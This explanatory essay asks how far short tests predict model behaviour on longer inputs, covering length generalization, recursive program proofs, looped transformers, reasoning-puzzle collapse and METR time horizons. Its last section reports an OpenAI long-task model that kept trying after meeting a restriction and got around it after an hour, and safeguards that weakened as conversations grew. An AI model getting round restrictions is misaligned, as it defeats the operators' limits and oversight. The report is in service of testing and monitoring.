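The growing burden of special cases is one possible explanation. Another is that short examples may never distinguish the right rule from a simpler wrong one. For example, in one of Henry and colleagues' tasks, the network reads a word over a 15-symbol alphabet and decides whether all 15 symbols have appeared. A random word of length 15 contains all of them only about three times in a million, compared with 9% of the time at length 30 and 78% at length 60.

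Suppose a developer can use 60,000 training symbols to teach a network to recognize words that contain every symbol in the alphabet. If they use 4,000 words of length 15, there is about a 1% chance that even one word contains every symbol. A network that always answers "no" would then almost certainly be right on the whole training set. It is also as simple as a network can be, so a preference for simple procedures would lead training to the wrong answer. If the developer uses 1,000 words of length 60 instead, about 780 contain every symbol, and the network has to learn to recognize them.

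Henry and colleagues varied the length and number of training words for this task and two others: detecting whether a word had switched between a's and b's a certain number of times, and listing the symbols that had followed the current one earlier in the word. They tested each network on words five times as long as its training words. Longer training words substantially reduced the number of examples needed for good accuracy, and often the total number of training symbols too.

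The analysis includes only runs that were right on every training example, to match the theory's assumptions. The results therefore show how networks that fit their training data behave on longer words, but not how often training produces such networks.

### Starting points, sizes and stopping times

Networks with the same accuracy on short inputs can differ greatly on long ones. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, two networks perfectly copied strings with no repeated symbols up to length 50. The smaller one, with two layers, one head and 64 numbers per position, correctly copied 99% of strings of 101 to 150 symbols. The larger one, with four layers, four heads and 256 numbers per position, copied none of them correctly.

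Size alone doesn't explain this. The two networks also had different learning rates and dropout rates (dropout switches off random parts of a network during training). On the most-frequent-letter task, a network with four layers, four heads and 256 numbers was almost perfect at every length. Starting points also matter, but again only on some tasks. They affect counting, for example, but not sorting.

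When training stops also matters. Huang and colleagues saved the smaller copying network at several points during training, and the table shows the share of strings it copied without mistakes.

| Training step | Up to 50 symbols | 51–100 | 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1,200 | 92.5% | 44.2% | 0.4% |
| 1,300 | 99.4% | 93.7% | 50.8% |
| 1,400 | 99.9% | 99.2% | 81.0% |
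| End | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.1% |

The gap is too large to be explained by long strings offering more chances for a mistake. At step 1,200, the accuracy on short strings implies an error on roughly 0.3% of symbols. If that rate were the same at every length, about two thirds of the longest strings would have been correct, but only 0.4% were. The network may already have been using the general method, with attention too weak to pick out one symbol among 150, or it may still have relied on something that worked only for short strings. Huang and colleagues could not extract a program from any of these earlier versions, so the experiment doesn't show which.

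A tester who saw only short strings would have found 99.4% accuracy at step 1,300, when half of the longest strings were wrong.

Some networks start to generalize only long after they have learned their training examples perfectly, which researchers call grokking. The usual demonstrations use tables such as addition modulo 97, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 97, so 60 + 50 gives 13. The network trains on part of the table and soon gets that part right, but it does badly on the rest for a long time before becoming accurate there too. One common explanation is that weight decay keeps shrinking the weights after the training error has vanished, which gradually favours a general method over memorized answers.

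Grokking in this form does not show that a network will work on longer inputs, because every problem in the table has two numbers and one answer. The same pressure could favour a procedure that works at every length, but only if that procedure needs smaller weights to fit the training inputs than the special cases do. Huang and colleagues' experiments could not have detected such a delayed improvement, because they stopped training as soon as a network was right on all test inputs of up to 50 symbols. Some of the networks that failed on longer inputs might have succeeded with more training.

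### Changing how the task is written

Developers can make a general procedure easier to find by rewriting the task. Zhou and colleagues put a letter before each digit and reversed the answer, so that 54 + 37 = 91 became

a5b4 + a3b7 > b1a9.

Labelling matching digits with the same letter lets the network find them by searching for that letter, so it doesn't have to calculate their positions. Because the answer starts with the last digit, each carry depends only on digits the network has already processed. Most networks trained on numbers of more than 40 digits made no errors on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries. Without these changes, networks were at chance just beyond the training length.

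A similar change worked for parity. The network wrote down the letter before each 1 in the input, followed by a sign for whether the number of 1s so far was even or odd. Some networks trained on up to 30 bits were perfect at 50, and so were all the networks trained on up to 40. Written steps like these work like a loop. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) puts the loop inside the network by running the same layers more times on harder problems, and reports better length generalization than its baselines.

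Writing out intermediate steps doesn't always help. Zhou and colleagues trained networks to find the most frequent symbol using steps that seemed natural to people but had no short RASP-L program. The networks learned more slowly and did worse on longer inputs, even when only the final answer was scored.

New ways of numbering positions have also helped, such as the random position numbers described earlier. Valle and Reid (2026), in *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, used a related method that leaves gaps in the position numbers during training. Their transformers had about a million weights and worked on sentences of nested brackets. The two tasks were to find the path to the deepest bracket and to find the largest group of neighbouring empty brackets inside the same pair.

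Networks trained on one sentence length and one depth or group size were right at least 98% of the time on new sentences of that kind. At other lengths, average accuracy ranged from 2% to 91%, depending on the task and training length. At other depths or group sizes, it was close to zero. Some networks went from total failure to perfect success when only the starting weights and training sample changed, so Valle and Reid averaged over ten runs.

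They then kept the length at 32 pairs of brackets and trained the networks on a range of depths or group sizes, leaving out some depths or sizes for testing. Half of the networks also learned to write intermediate steps that removed irrelevant brackets one stage at a time.

| Task | Values left out | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepest path | Middle | 80.5% | 98.0% |
| Deepest path | Highest | 50.9% | 66.7% |
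| Deepest path | Lowest | 39.6% | 21.6% |
| Largest group | Middle | 85.8% | 97.1% |
| Largest group | Highest | 23.9% | 62.2% |
| Largest group | Lowest | 43.9% | 41.0% |

Writing out the steps made the networks nearly perfect at depths between those in the training data. It also helped at greater depths, but accuracy there stayed below 70%. At the lowest depths, it made the networks worse at finding the deepest path, probably because shallow sentences contain more brackets to remove and so need more steps than the networks had practised. In Valle and Reid's experiments, a tester who tried only depths within the trained range could therefore have found a network almost always right and learned little about how it handled deeper sentences, even though these were no longer than the ones it got right.

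## Can a learned system be built so that small checks cover large inputs?

Small checks can cover inputs of every size if a learned system splits each problem into steps, each step depends on only a bounded part of the problem, and the network starts every step in the same state. In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, Cai, Shin and Song (2017) built networks that meet these conditions and proved some of the networks correct on inputs of any length. Most later designs meet the conditions only in part.

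### A controller that calls itself

Cai and colleagues started from the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, which Scott Reed and Nando de Freitas introduced in 2016. It consists of an LSTM, here called the controller, and a scratch pad that ordinary code maintains. For addition, the scratch pad has a row for each of the two numbers, one for the carries and one for the answer. A pointer marks one cell in each row, and the controller reads only those four cells. At each step, it can start a subprogram, write a symbol, move a pointer or finish. It trains on traces, which list every step of a correct program, not just on questions and answers.

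When the controller starts a subprogram, the system saves the controller's memory on a stack and resets it to zero, then restores the saved memory when the subprogram finishes. In the original version of addition, a single call handles the whole sum. It adds the current column, moves the pointers one column left, and repeats both until no digits remain. On a 5,000-digit sum, that call's memory goes through about 10,000 steps without a reset.

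Cai and colleagues kept the network and changed the traces, so that the addition program ends by calling itself:

```
ADD:
    if the current column is empty: return
    add the current column; write the digit and any carry
    move all four pointers one column left
    ADD
```

Every call now takes the same few steps and starts with an empty memory. The scratch pad keeps the carry between calls.

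They did the same for two sorting methods and for topological sort, which orders items so that each comes after everything it depends on. The table compares the two versions. Its percentages come from 30 random problems at each length.

| Task | Training traces | Without recursion | With recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 200, up to 3 digits | Right up to 5,000 digits | Right up to 5,000 digits |
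| Topological sort | 6, with 5 or 7 items | Right up to 120 items | Right up to 120 items |
| Quicksort | 4, with 5 items | 100% at 7, 30% at 20, 0% at 70 | 100% up to 70 |
| Bubble sort | 100, with 2 items | 7% at 3, 0% at 8 | 100% up to 90 |
| Bubble sort, variant | 3, with 6 or 7 items | 100% at 5, 87% at 7, 7% at 8 | 100% up to 70 |

On addition and topological sort, the two versions differed only when training data were very scarce. After training on five one-digit sums, the recursive adder could do long additions made up of those five sums, but the non-recursive one could not.

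The last row shows the danger of short tests most clearly. The variant without recursion sorted every test array of up to five items but almost always fails on arrays of eight, so a tester who stopped at five would have approved it.

### Why a finite check is a proof

Suppose the controller takes the right steps in every situation that can arise within one call of ADD. When no columns remain, the call correctly returns. If the controller correctly finishes every sum with *n* columns left, it also correctly finishes every sum with *n* + 1, because the call adds one column, moves the pointers and leaves a sum with *n* columns to the next call. By induction, the controller adds correctly at every length.

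That leaves the finitely many situations within one call. Each call involves only the current column and the one to its left. The current column can hold 100 pairs of digits, with or without an incoming carry, and the next can hold another 100 pairs, which makes 20,000 combinations. The leftmost column contributes another 100 one-digit sums and 81 pairs of digits with an incoming carry, where neither digit can be 0 because the numbers have no leading zeros. The total is 20,181, the number of sums in Cai and colleagues' verification set. They also assume that the two numbers have the same number of digits, and say that slightly more sums would remove both assumptions.

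No sum in this set needs more than three digits, two for the columns and one to produce a carry. If the controller made a mistake on a 5,000-digit sum, the mistake would happen in a particular call, and one of these short sums would put the controller in the same situation. Any mistake on a longer sum therefore implies a mistake on a sum of at most three digits.

The other verification sets are even smaller, with 73 graphs for topological sort and one ten-item array each for quicksort and the bubble sort variant. The quicksort array is 8, 2, 1, 2, 0, 8, 5, 8, 3, 7. One array is enough because the controller receives only four true-or-false facts, such as whether one item is at most as large as another, not the items themselves. Sorting these ten items produces every sequence of facts that can occur within a call. Cai and colleagues compared every step, not just the sorted result, with the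 correct program's, and the trained controllers passed.

The induction depends on the reset. Without it, the memory after 5,000 columns could hold values that never arise in a three-digit sum, and no finite set of sums would cover them. A partial reset does not help much. When Cai and colleagues made only the outermost loop of bubble sort recursive, the two inner loops still ran for the length of the array, and accuracy was 23% on arrays of three items and zero on arrays of eight.

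### What people supplied

The proof also relies on human work. The pointers, the scratch pad and the stack are hand-written code, and the proof assumes that they work at every size. People also chose the subprograms, wrote the traces and worked out which situations can arise. If they missed a situation, the proof would be invalid.

These choices determined whether a check was possible. The first version of bubble sort let the controller read the digits, which produced far too many situations to check, so Cai and colleagues gave it only the results of comparing the digits. Their first version of quicksort worked just as well in tests, but it had so many functions and observations that they had trouble listing the cases, so they simplified it.

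The controller also receives its digits as exact symbols. If it had to read photographs of handwritten digits, the number of situations could be infinite, and Cai and colleagues say their procedure would be inadequate. In effect, they trained a network to fill in the local rules of a program whose overall structure people had already designed.

### Running the same layers more times

Looped transformers avoid the limit of a fixed number of layers by running longer inputs through the same layers more times. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* specifies how many passes each training example needs but scores only the final answer. For parity, a sequence of *n* bits gets *n* passes. Since the answer must be right after 9 passes for a 9-bit example and after 10 for a 10-bit example, training favours a pass that works as a reusable step. For new inputs, developers can again specify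 the number of passes, or the network can stop at the pass where its confidence in its answer is highest.

This resembles the recursive controller but has no reset. Each pass starts from the numbers that the previous one produced, and these can drift.

Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested such networks on a tracking task in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*. Five people each hold a ball of a different colour, pairs of people swap balls, and the network has to report who holds which colour at the end. The networks were trained on sequences of 2 to 10 swaps. The table shows how often they got all five answers right on longer sequences.

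| Network | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Looped, 1 layer | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| Fixed, 7 layers | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| Looped, 4 layers, wider | 99.4% | 35.1% |
| Fixed, 12 layers, wider | 38.1% | 0.0% |

Looping clearly helps, but even the best looped networks were close to guessing at 40 to 80 swaps. The larger looped network's accuracy fell from 99.4% at around 15 swaps to 35% at 20 to 40 swaps. If it made mistakes at a constant rate per swap, its accuracy at 30 swaps would be about 99%, so the later steps must be much less reliable than the earlier ones.

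The input format matters just as much. In the results above, each swap is one token. When Jung and colleagues wrote each swap as a short sentence instead, the one-layer looped network failed to learn the task without position information. With ordinary position numbers, it learned the task perfectly for up to 10 swaps but was right 0.3% of the time for 11 to 19.

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) examines why the steps deteriorate in looped transformers. In its main task, the network starts from one entity and follows a list of relations, such as "employer of" and then "founder of", to another. Training used inputs of up to 12 tokens. In one design, the network kept the current entity at the last position and applied the next relation at each pass. When the researchers replaced that entity with one from another example, the network applied the next relation to the replacement,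 even at steps beyond the training length, so it had learned a genuine step.

The step needs a signal that marks which relation comes next. This signal stayed near 28 up to the fifteenth relation, then fell to 16 at the twenty-first and 9 at the twenty-third. The stored entity deteriorated too. On inputs of 30 tokens, the network took the right step only 5.5% of the time between relations 12 and 19. When Liang and colleagues replaced its stored state with the one from the first 20 tokens of the same input, this rose to 83.6%. The step still worked from a clean state, which the recursive controller's reset guarantees.

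A network can also use a shortcut to get long inputs right. In another of their tasks, each step multiplies the current number by the next input, adds 1 and takes the remainder after dividing by 50. If the next input is 10, the current numbers 3 and 8 both lead to 31, so the difference disappears. After enough such steps, the answer depends only on the last few inputs. Liang and colleagues found networks that were right on longer inputs although their early intermediate values were hard to recover. A tester could make the task harder by using only inputs that share no factor with 50, such as 3, 7 and 9, because then no step erases a difference.

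### A loop with exact steps

A looped transformer can avoid drift. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) designed one with 280 adjustable weights that evaluates fully bracketed logical expressions. In each pass, it counts opening and closing brackets to find the most deeply nested expressions, replaces each with its value and leaves everything else unchanged. For example, ((1 or 0) and (not 0)) becomes (1 and 1) after one pass and 1 after the next.

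Ito and colleagues prove by induction that this works at every depth. Each pass reduces an expression's depth by one without changing its value, so an expression of depth *d* takes *d* passes. The network has to evaluate only ten possible innermost expressions correctly, two with "not" and eight with "and" or "or". The weights that count brackets are limited to −1, 0 and 1, and each value is an exact symbol, so small errors cannot accumulate.

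That proof covers a version whose weights Ito and colleagues set by hand. They also trained the same design from random weights on logical expressions, arithmetic and list operations of depth one and two. Training converged in 28 of 30 runs. The resulting networks were right on every test from depth 3 to 30, with 100 problems at each depth, some longer than 41,000 tokens. Ordinary looped transformers with the same training did little better than guessing on logical expressions of depth three, even with the right number of passes.

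The trained networks learned the same bracket-counting weights as the hand-built one, but their attention weights often differed, so the proof does not apply to them directly. Running a trained network on the ten innermost expressions would probably provide most of the missing assurance, because the design fixes the rest of each pass. The design also requires complete brackets, and Ito and colleagues say it does not directly support long addition, where a carry may have to pass through every digit.

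The relevant measure of scope here is depth rather than length. *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (2025) reports that transformers' accuracy on logical expressions had a correlation of −0.92 with depth and only −0.21 with length. Tests on long but shallow expressions would therefore be weak evidence of accuracy on deep ones.

### A million moves, one call each

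*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) splits the Towers of Hanoi puzzle into small steps for an ordinary language model. The player has to move a stack of disks of different sizes to the third of three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier work, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but failed completely with more.

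Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for every move. Each prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. The strategy alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that does not involve it. The model returns the next move and the new position, which go into the next prompt. Each call, like a call of the recursive controller, starts without the earlier history.

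The model got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong, which makes a million correct moves in a row practically impossible. The system therefore asks for each move several times, until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability *p* and there is a single wrong alternative, the vote picks the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

With *p* = 0.999 and independent errors, a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of completing the puzzle without a mistake, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The system also discards answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the error rate rose to around 10% above about 700 tokens.

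The system solved the puzzle without an error when the winning answer for each move had to lead by three votes. This required at least three votes per move, or more than 3.1 million calls in total. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the cost of a task with *s* steps grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*, because the necessary lead grows with the logarithm of *s*. Using a small model saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models the team considered.

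Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step. If the model were right 40% of the time at some step, voting until one answer led by three would pick the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten would pick it less than 2% of the time. One step came close to failing this way and took 18 votes. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and the wrong answers followed the right strategy but mistook the bottom disk on the third peg for the top one.

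Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated the error rate from a random sample of 10,000 moves. Such a sample measures the average error rate well but has only about a 1% chance of including any particular move. If the model always failed on one move out of the million, the sample would probably miss it, and the full run would still fail. The controller's verification set avoids this problem because it contains every situation, but a 20-disk puzzle has about 3.5 billion possible positions.

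People also provided the strategy and decided what counts as a step. In a small experiment on multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues let the model split up the problems itself. With enough votes, the system solved all the multiplications of two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers, so accuracy still fell with length.

### Letting the model write a program

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a program could solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test how many steps a language model can carry out. Someone who only wants the moves could ask the model for this:

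```
hanoi(n, from, to, spare):
    if n = 0: return
    hanoi(n − 1, from, spare, to)
    print "move disk n from", from, "to", to
    hanoi(n − 1, spare, to, from)
```

The computer then produces all 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks without calling the model again, so the network's behaviour on long inputs no longer affects the answer. Testing the program with one to five disks means checking 57 moves. The program is short, treats every number of disks alike and contains no large constant, so ordinary small-scope reasoning applies and these tests are good evidence about 20 disks.

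The inference does not cover how the model turns the request into a program. A model that misunderstands the task may write a correct program for a different task. Tests written by the same model could contain the same misunderstanding, so the expected answers should come from another source, as they did when researchers checked Galileo against a separate solver.

A model can also make errors when it copies long inputs into its code. For example, it can drop or shift a digit in one of two 200-digit numbers, and even a correct program will then add the wrong numbers. The program can avoid this by reading the numbers directly from a file.

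Like any other code, model-written code can contain size constants and separate rules for each length, though a reader can usually see them. Other limits are harder to spot. By default, Python stops a program after about 1,000 nested calls, so a recursive adder that makes one call per digit would pass every short test and crash on a 5,000-digit sum. Cai and colleagues mention the same risk for their controller and suggest reusing a call's stack space when its last step is to call itself.

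Each check also covers just one program. If the model writes a new program for every request, a clean result for one program is only indirect evidence about the next. And nobody knows how to write a short program for some tasks, such as recognizing a face.

A program extracted from a trained network may not match the network for every input length. For example, the proof for the extracted adder described earlier does not cover the original network, whose weights differ slightly from the rounded ones in the program. A developer who keeps using the network needs evidence that these differences never change an answer. Running the extracted program instead removes that need, since the network was only used to help find the program.

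## How far do short tests carry for today's language models?

Short tests of a large language model can help predict how it does on longer inputs when its errors build up steadily with length. They reveal little about failures that occur only on longer inputs. Researchers can extract a whole program from some small networks but not yet from a model of this size, so most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns how often models are right as the problem, the text or the conversation grows.

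### Puzzles of adjustable size

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested language models on four puzzles whose rules stay the same at every size. It focused on reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which write out long intermediate working before they answer. One puzzle was the Towers of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping, equal numbers of red and blue checkers on a line have to swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over a single checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another agent unless their own agent is there too. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks.

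The researchers collected 25 answers per model at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator. Accuracy fell gradually as the puzzles grew, then dropped to nearly zero. The table shows roughly where that drop occurred for most of the reasoning models.

| Puzzle | Size at collapse | Moves in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Towers of Hanoi | 7 to 8 disks | 127 to 255 |
| Checker Jumping | 4 checkers of each colour | 24 |
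| River Crossing | 3 pairs | 11 |

A tester who stopped at five disks would have found Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always right on the Tower of Hanoi. In one sense, this test would have been exhaustive, because the puzzle has only one starting position for each number of disks. But a language model usually picks each token partly at random, so the tester has to repeat every case. If a model solves a puzzle 25 times out of 25, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that its success rate is at least 89%.

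Success on one puzzle also doesn't guarantee success on another that needs fewer moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed on River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so they may rarely have appeared in the models' training data.

Two of their findings are hard to explain if a model follows the same procedure at every puzzle size. When they put the solution method in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it, accuracy still collapsed at about the same size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. The shortest solution for twelve disks begins with the entire solution for ten, because the top ten disks must reach the third peg before the eleventh can move. A model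 that followed one procedure would therefore make the same first 1,023 moves in both puzzles. Chance may explain part of the difference, but the size of the puzzle seems to have affected moves that should not depend on it.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025) soon replied to the study with a short comment written largely by the language model Claude Opus. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* points out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, but the study had counted the models' answers to such puzzles as failures. Shojaee and colleagues then restricted the analysis to fewer than six pairs. Their main result for this puzzle still holds, since most models already failed at three pairs.

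Lawsen also argues that the models ran into length limits on their answers. A move takes about ten tokens to write, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens has room for the 12-disk solution but not much more. The collapse came well before that. Lawsen says this is because models stop early on purpose, and cites an answer in which a model said it would stop to keep the list from getting too long.

This can't be the main explanation if the models make wrong moves before they stop. With eight disks, the full list takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. They also tested whether random token choice caused the errors, but DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at eight disks when it always took the most probable token.

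Lawsen then asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models were very accurate, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The result shows that the models can state the method and that writing code avoids the problem, but not how reliably they can carry out the steps themselves.

### Retests with other designs

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) separated answer length from puzzle size by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Each prompt started from the position where the previous answer ended. The model made ten attempts at every size from three to ten disks and still had trouble at around eight. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reached a similar view of output limits from different evidence, since no answer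 in its tests reached the limit of 30,000 tokens.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw a different failure when they had two copies of the model take turns at the puzzle. From four disks on, the pair often made only legal moves but shuffled disks back and forth without finishing. A test that asks for a single short answer cannot reveal such a loop, which takes many turns to appear.

Their results on River Crossing are more favorable to small-scope checking. They used only solvable puzzles, and the model reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. But it struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, probably because those puzzles have very few valid solutions. Testing every solvable combination of up to five pairs would have found these hard cases, which testing only the largest puzzle would have missed.

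All these models date from 2025, so the exact disk counts are probably out of date. But the number of disks at which models collapse should rise only slowly as models improve, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A model that makes mistakes a tenth as often per move can handle only about three more disks. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which applies the same design to nine families of puzzles, also attributes the sharp collapse on the Towers of Hanoi to local errors that compound as the solution doubles in length.

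### Small errors that build up

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests language models on the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, varying only the number of moves requested. The disks carry shuffled labels so that a memorized solution doesn't help. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the decline fitted a formula for small random errors that accumulate. The same formula fitted results on a second task, finding the largest possible sum of items in a list without using two neighbours (for 3, 5, 4, the answer is 3 + 4 = 7). The paper concludes that accumulated errors, rather than a failure of reasoning, cause the collapse on the puzzle.

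If that is right, a tester can measure accuracy at several short lengths and extrapolate to longer ones. In the simplest case, mistakes are independent and equally likely on every move, like the errors on borderline carries in long addition. Under that assumption, a model that solves the five-disk puzzle 98% of the time would get about 0.065% of moves wrong. It should solve eight disks about 85% of the time, ten disks 51% and twelve disks 7%.

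Shojaee and colleagues measured a much steeper collapse, so the models must have become less reliable per move as the puzzles grew. Errors accumulating inside a network could cause this, as could attention spreading over a longer text. But a tester with results for only one to five disks would have little information about how fast the error rate rises. Short tests therefore predict a decline best when they include its beginning.

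Puzzles also mix two effects, since a larger puzzle is harder and takes more text to solve. A cleaner test of context length, the amount of text a model has to work with, would keep the question the same and add irrelevant text around it. The model in Meyerson and colleagues' million-move experiment made more errors on long answers, but length may not have been the cause, because a model that has started to go wrong may also write more. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives more direct evidence. It reports that OpenAI's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs and that training them on this ability helped, but it gives no figures for the decline or the improvement.

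### The longest tasks in METR's test set

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures size by how long a task takes a skilled person. Its 50% time horizon, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is the task length at which it predicts that a model succeeds half the time. METR gives a model tasks of many lengths, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

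*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and β sets how quickly success falls with length.

The estimate is reliable only if the test set contains enough tasks that the model fails. In January, METR (2026) had 228 tasks. Of these, 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. If all 31 were to take exactly eight hours and β were 1, a model that solved 25 of them would have a horizon of 33 hours, and solving three more would raise it to 75 hours.

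METR's actual figures were similarly imprecise. Its range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, as Understanding AI reported, and a METR researcher stressed that the measurement was extremely noisy. In March, METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. In May, it added a notice to its tracker that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time.

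METR has since extended the test set. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that capabilities were getting harder to measure. The update includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models had to design new evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Short tasks that a computer can score would probably not have revealed this weakness, because choosing what is worth testing is a different skill from passing a test.

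Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, then rises steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A tester who used only the shorter tasks could easily conclude, wrongly, that length makes no difference.

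Task length also leaves much of an agent's success unexplained. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The times these tasks take people are uncertain too. According to *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 but would hardly change how fast they double.

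AI agents do worse on real work than benchmarks suggest. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026 agents inside OpenAI completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. Both rates had at least doubled since March. By contrast, the low end of METR's estimated range for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, is five hours. Ramez Naam uses similar data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most real work. The gap between benchmarks and real use comes from the kind of task as well as its length, so adding longer tasks of the same kind would only partly close it.

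### Safeguards in long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges than in long ones. As a conversation grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade. For example, the model may point a distressed person to a crisis line at first, but many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented. A tester who checked only the first reply would miss this failure.

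OpenAI has since reported improvements, with an updated model more than 95% reliable even in longer and more challenging conversations, according to company figures published in The Decoder. If that figure counts whole conversations, a 95% rate means one in 20 goes wrong. If it counts single replies, and mistakes are independent, only about 8% of 50-reply conversations would be free of mistakes at that rate.

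OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes later training for cases in which danger becomes clear only gradually. In long test conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases involving suicide and self-harm and by 16% in those involving harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI also ran these tests on its own models, so measurements by an outside team would be stronger evidence.

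Some of these cases depend on context more than on length. A request may be harmless by itself but alarming after something the user wrote earlier. A tester can often reduce such a conversation to two or three messages, just as deleting items shrinks a failing list, and include it in a set of short tests. But some failures of safety training appear only with very long inputs. If the safeguards weaken because of the number of messages, deleting messages makes the failure disappear, as deleting the leading zeros did for the Neural GPU.

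The same problem is more serious for models that work alone for hours. In 2026 OpenAI gave a limited group of its staff access to a model trained for long tasks, and saw unwanted behaviour that its pre-release tests had missed. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction. This one often kept trying, and in one case it found a way around the restriction after about an hour, so a ten-minute test would not have recorded the violation.

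OpenAI also saw sequences in which each action looked acceptable but the outcome was one nobody would have approved. It paused access, built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that examines the whole run rather than single actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

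### What a clean result on short dialogues supports

Testers can check only a sample of short dialogues, so a test with no failures supports a claim about the failure rate in similar dialogues of similar length. Suppose a model gives 10,000 replies in 1,000 short conversations without a failure. If failures in different replies are independent, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.03% of such replies fail.

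Extending this to long conversations requires assuming that the failure rate per reply stays the same. If it does, a conversation with 200 replies has at most about a 6% chance of containing a failure. If the rate rises with length, as OpenAI's statement of August 2025 implies, the 6% limit is too low, and the short conversations don't show by how much. A tester can improve the estimate by measuring the rate at 10, 20 and 40 replies to see whether it rises.

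Extrapolating from short tests works for falling accuracy, where a weakness is present from the start and grows. It fails for behaviour that only begins during a long run, such as an hour of repeated attempts to get past a restriction. The rate of that behaviour in short tests is zero, and a curve fitted to zeros predicts zero at every length. Running more short tests would not improve the prediction, though it would make the tester more confident in it.

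One could reasonably reply that developers now train models on long documents and long runs as well as short inputs, whereas the small networks that failed at 41 symbols were trained on nothing longer than 40. Once training covers the lengths that people use, a model no longer has to extrapolate to handle a long conversation. OpenAI's results support this, since training on long runs and training for sensitive conversations both improved its models' behaviour at greater lengths.

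Even a model trained on long inputs may have met few of the rare situations that only long inputs contain, as happened to the Neural GPU with long chains of carries. The number of possible conversations also multiplies with every message, so training and testing cover a smaller share of the long ones. Developers can find out whether training on long inputs worked only by testing at those lengths. OpenAI now recommends tests as long as the runs models perform in real use, together with monitoring after release, because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.
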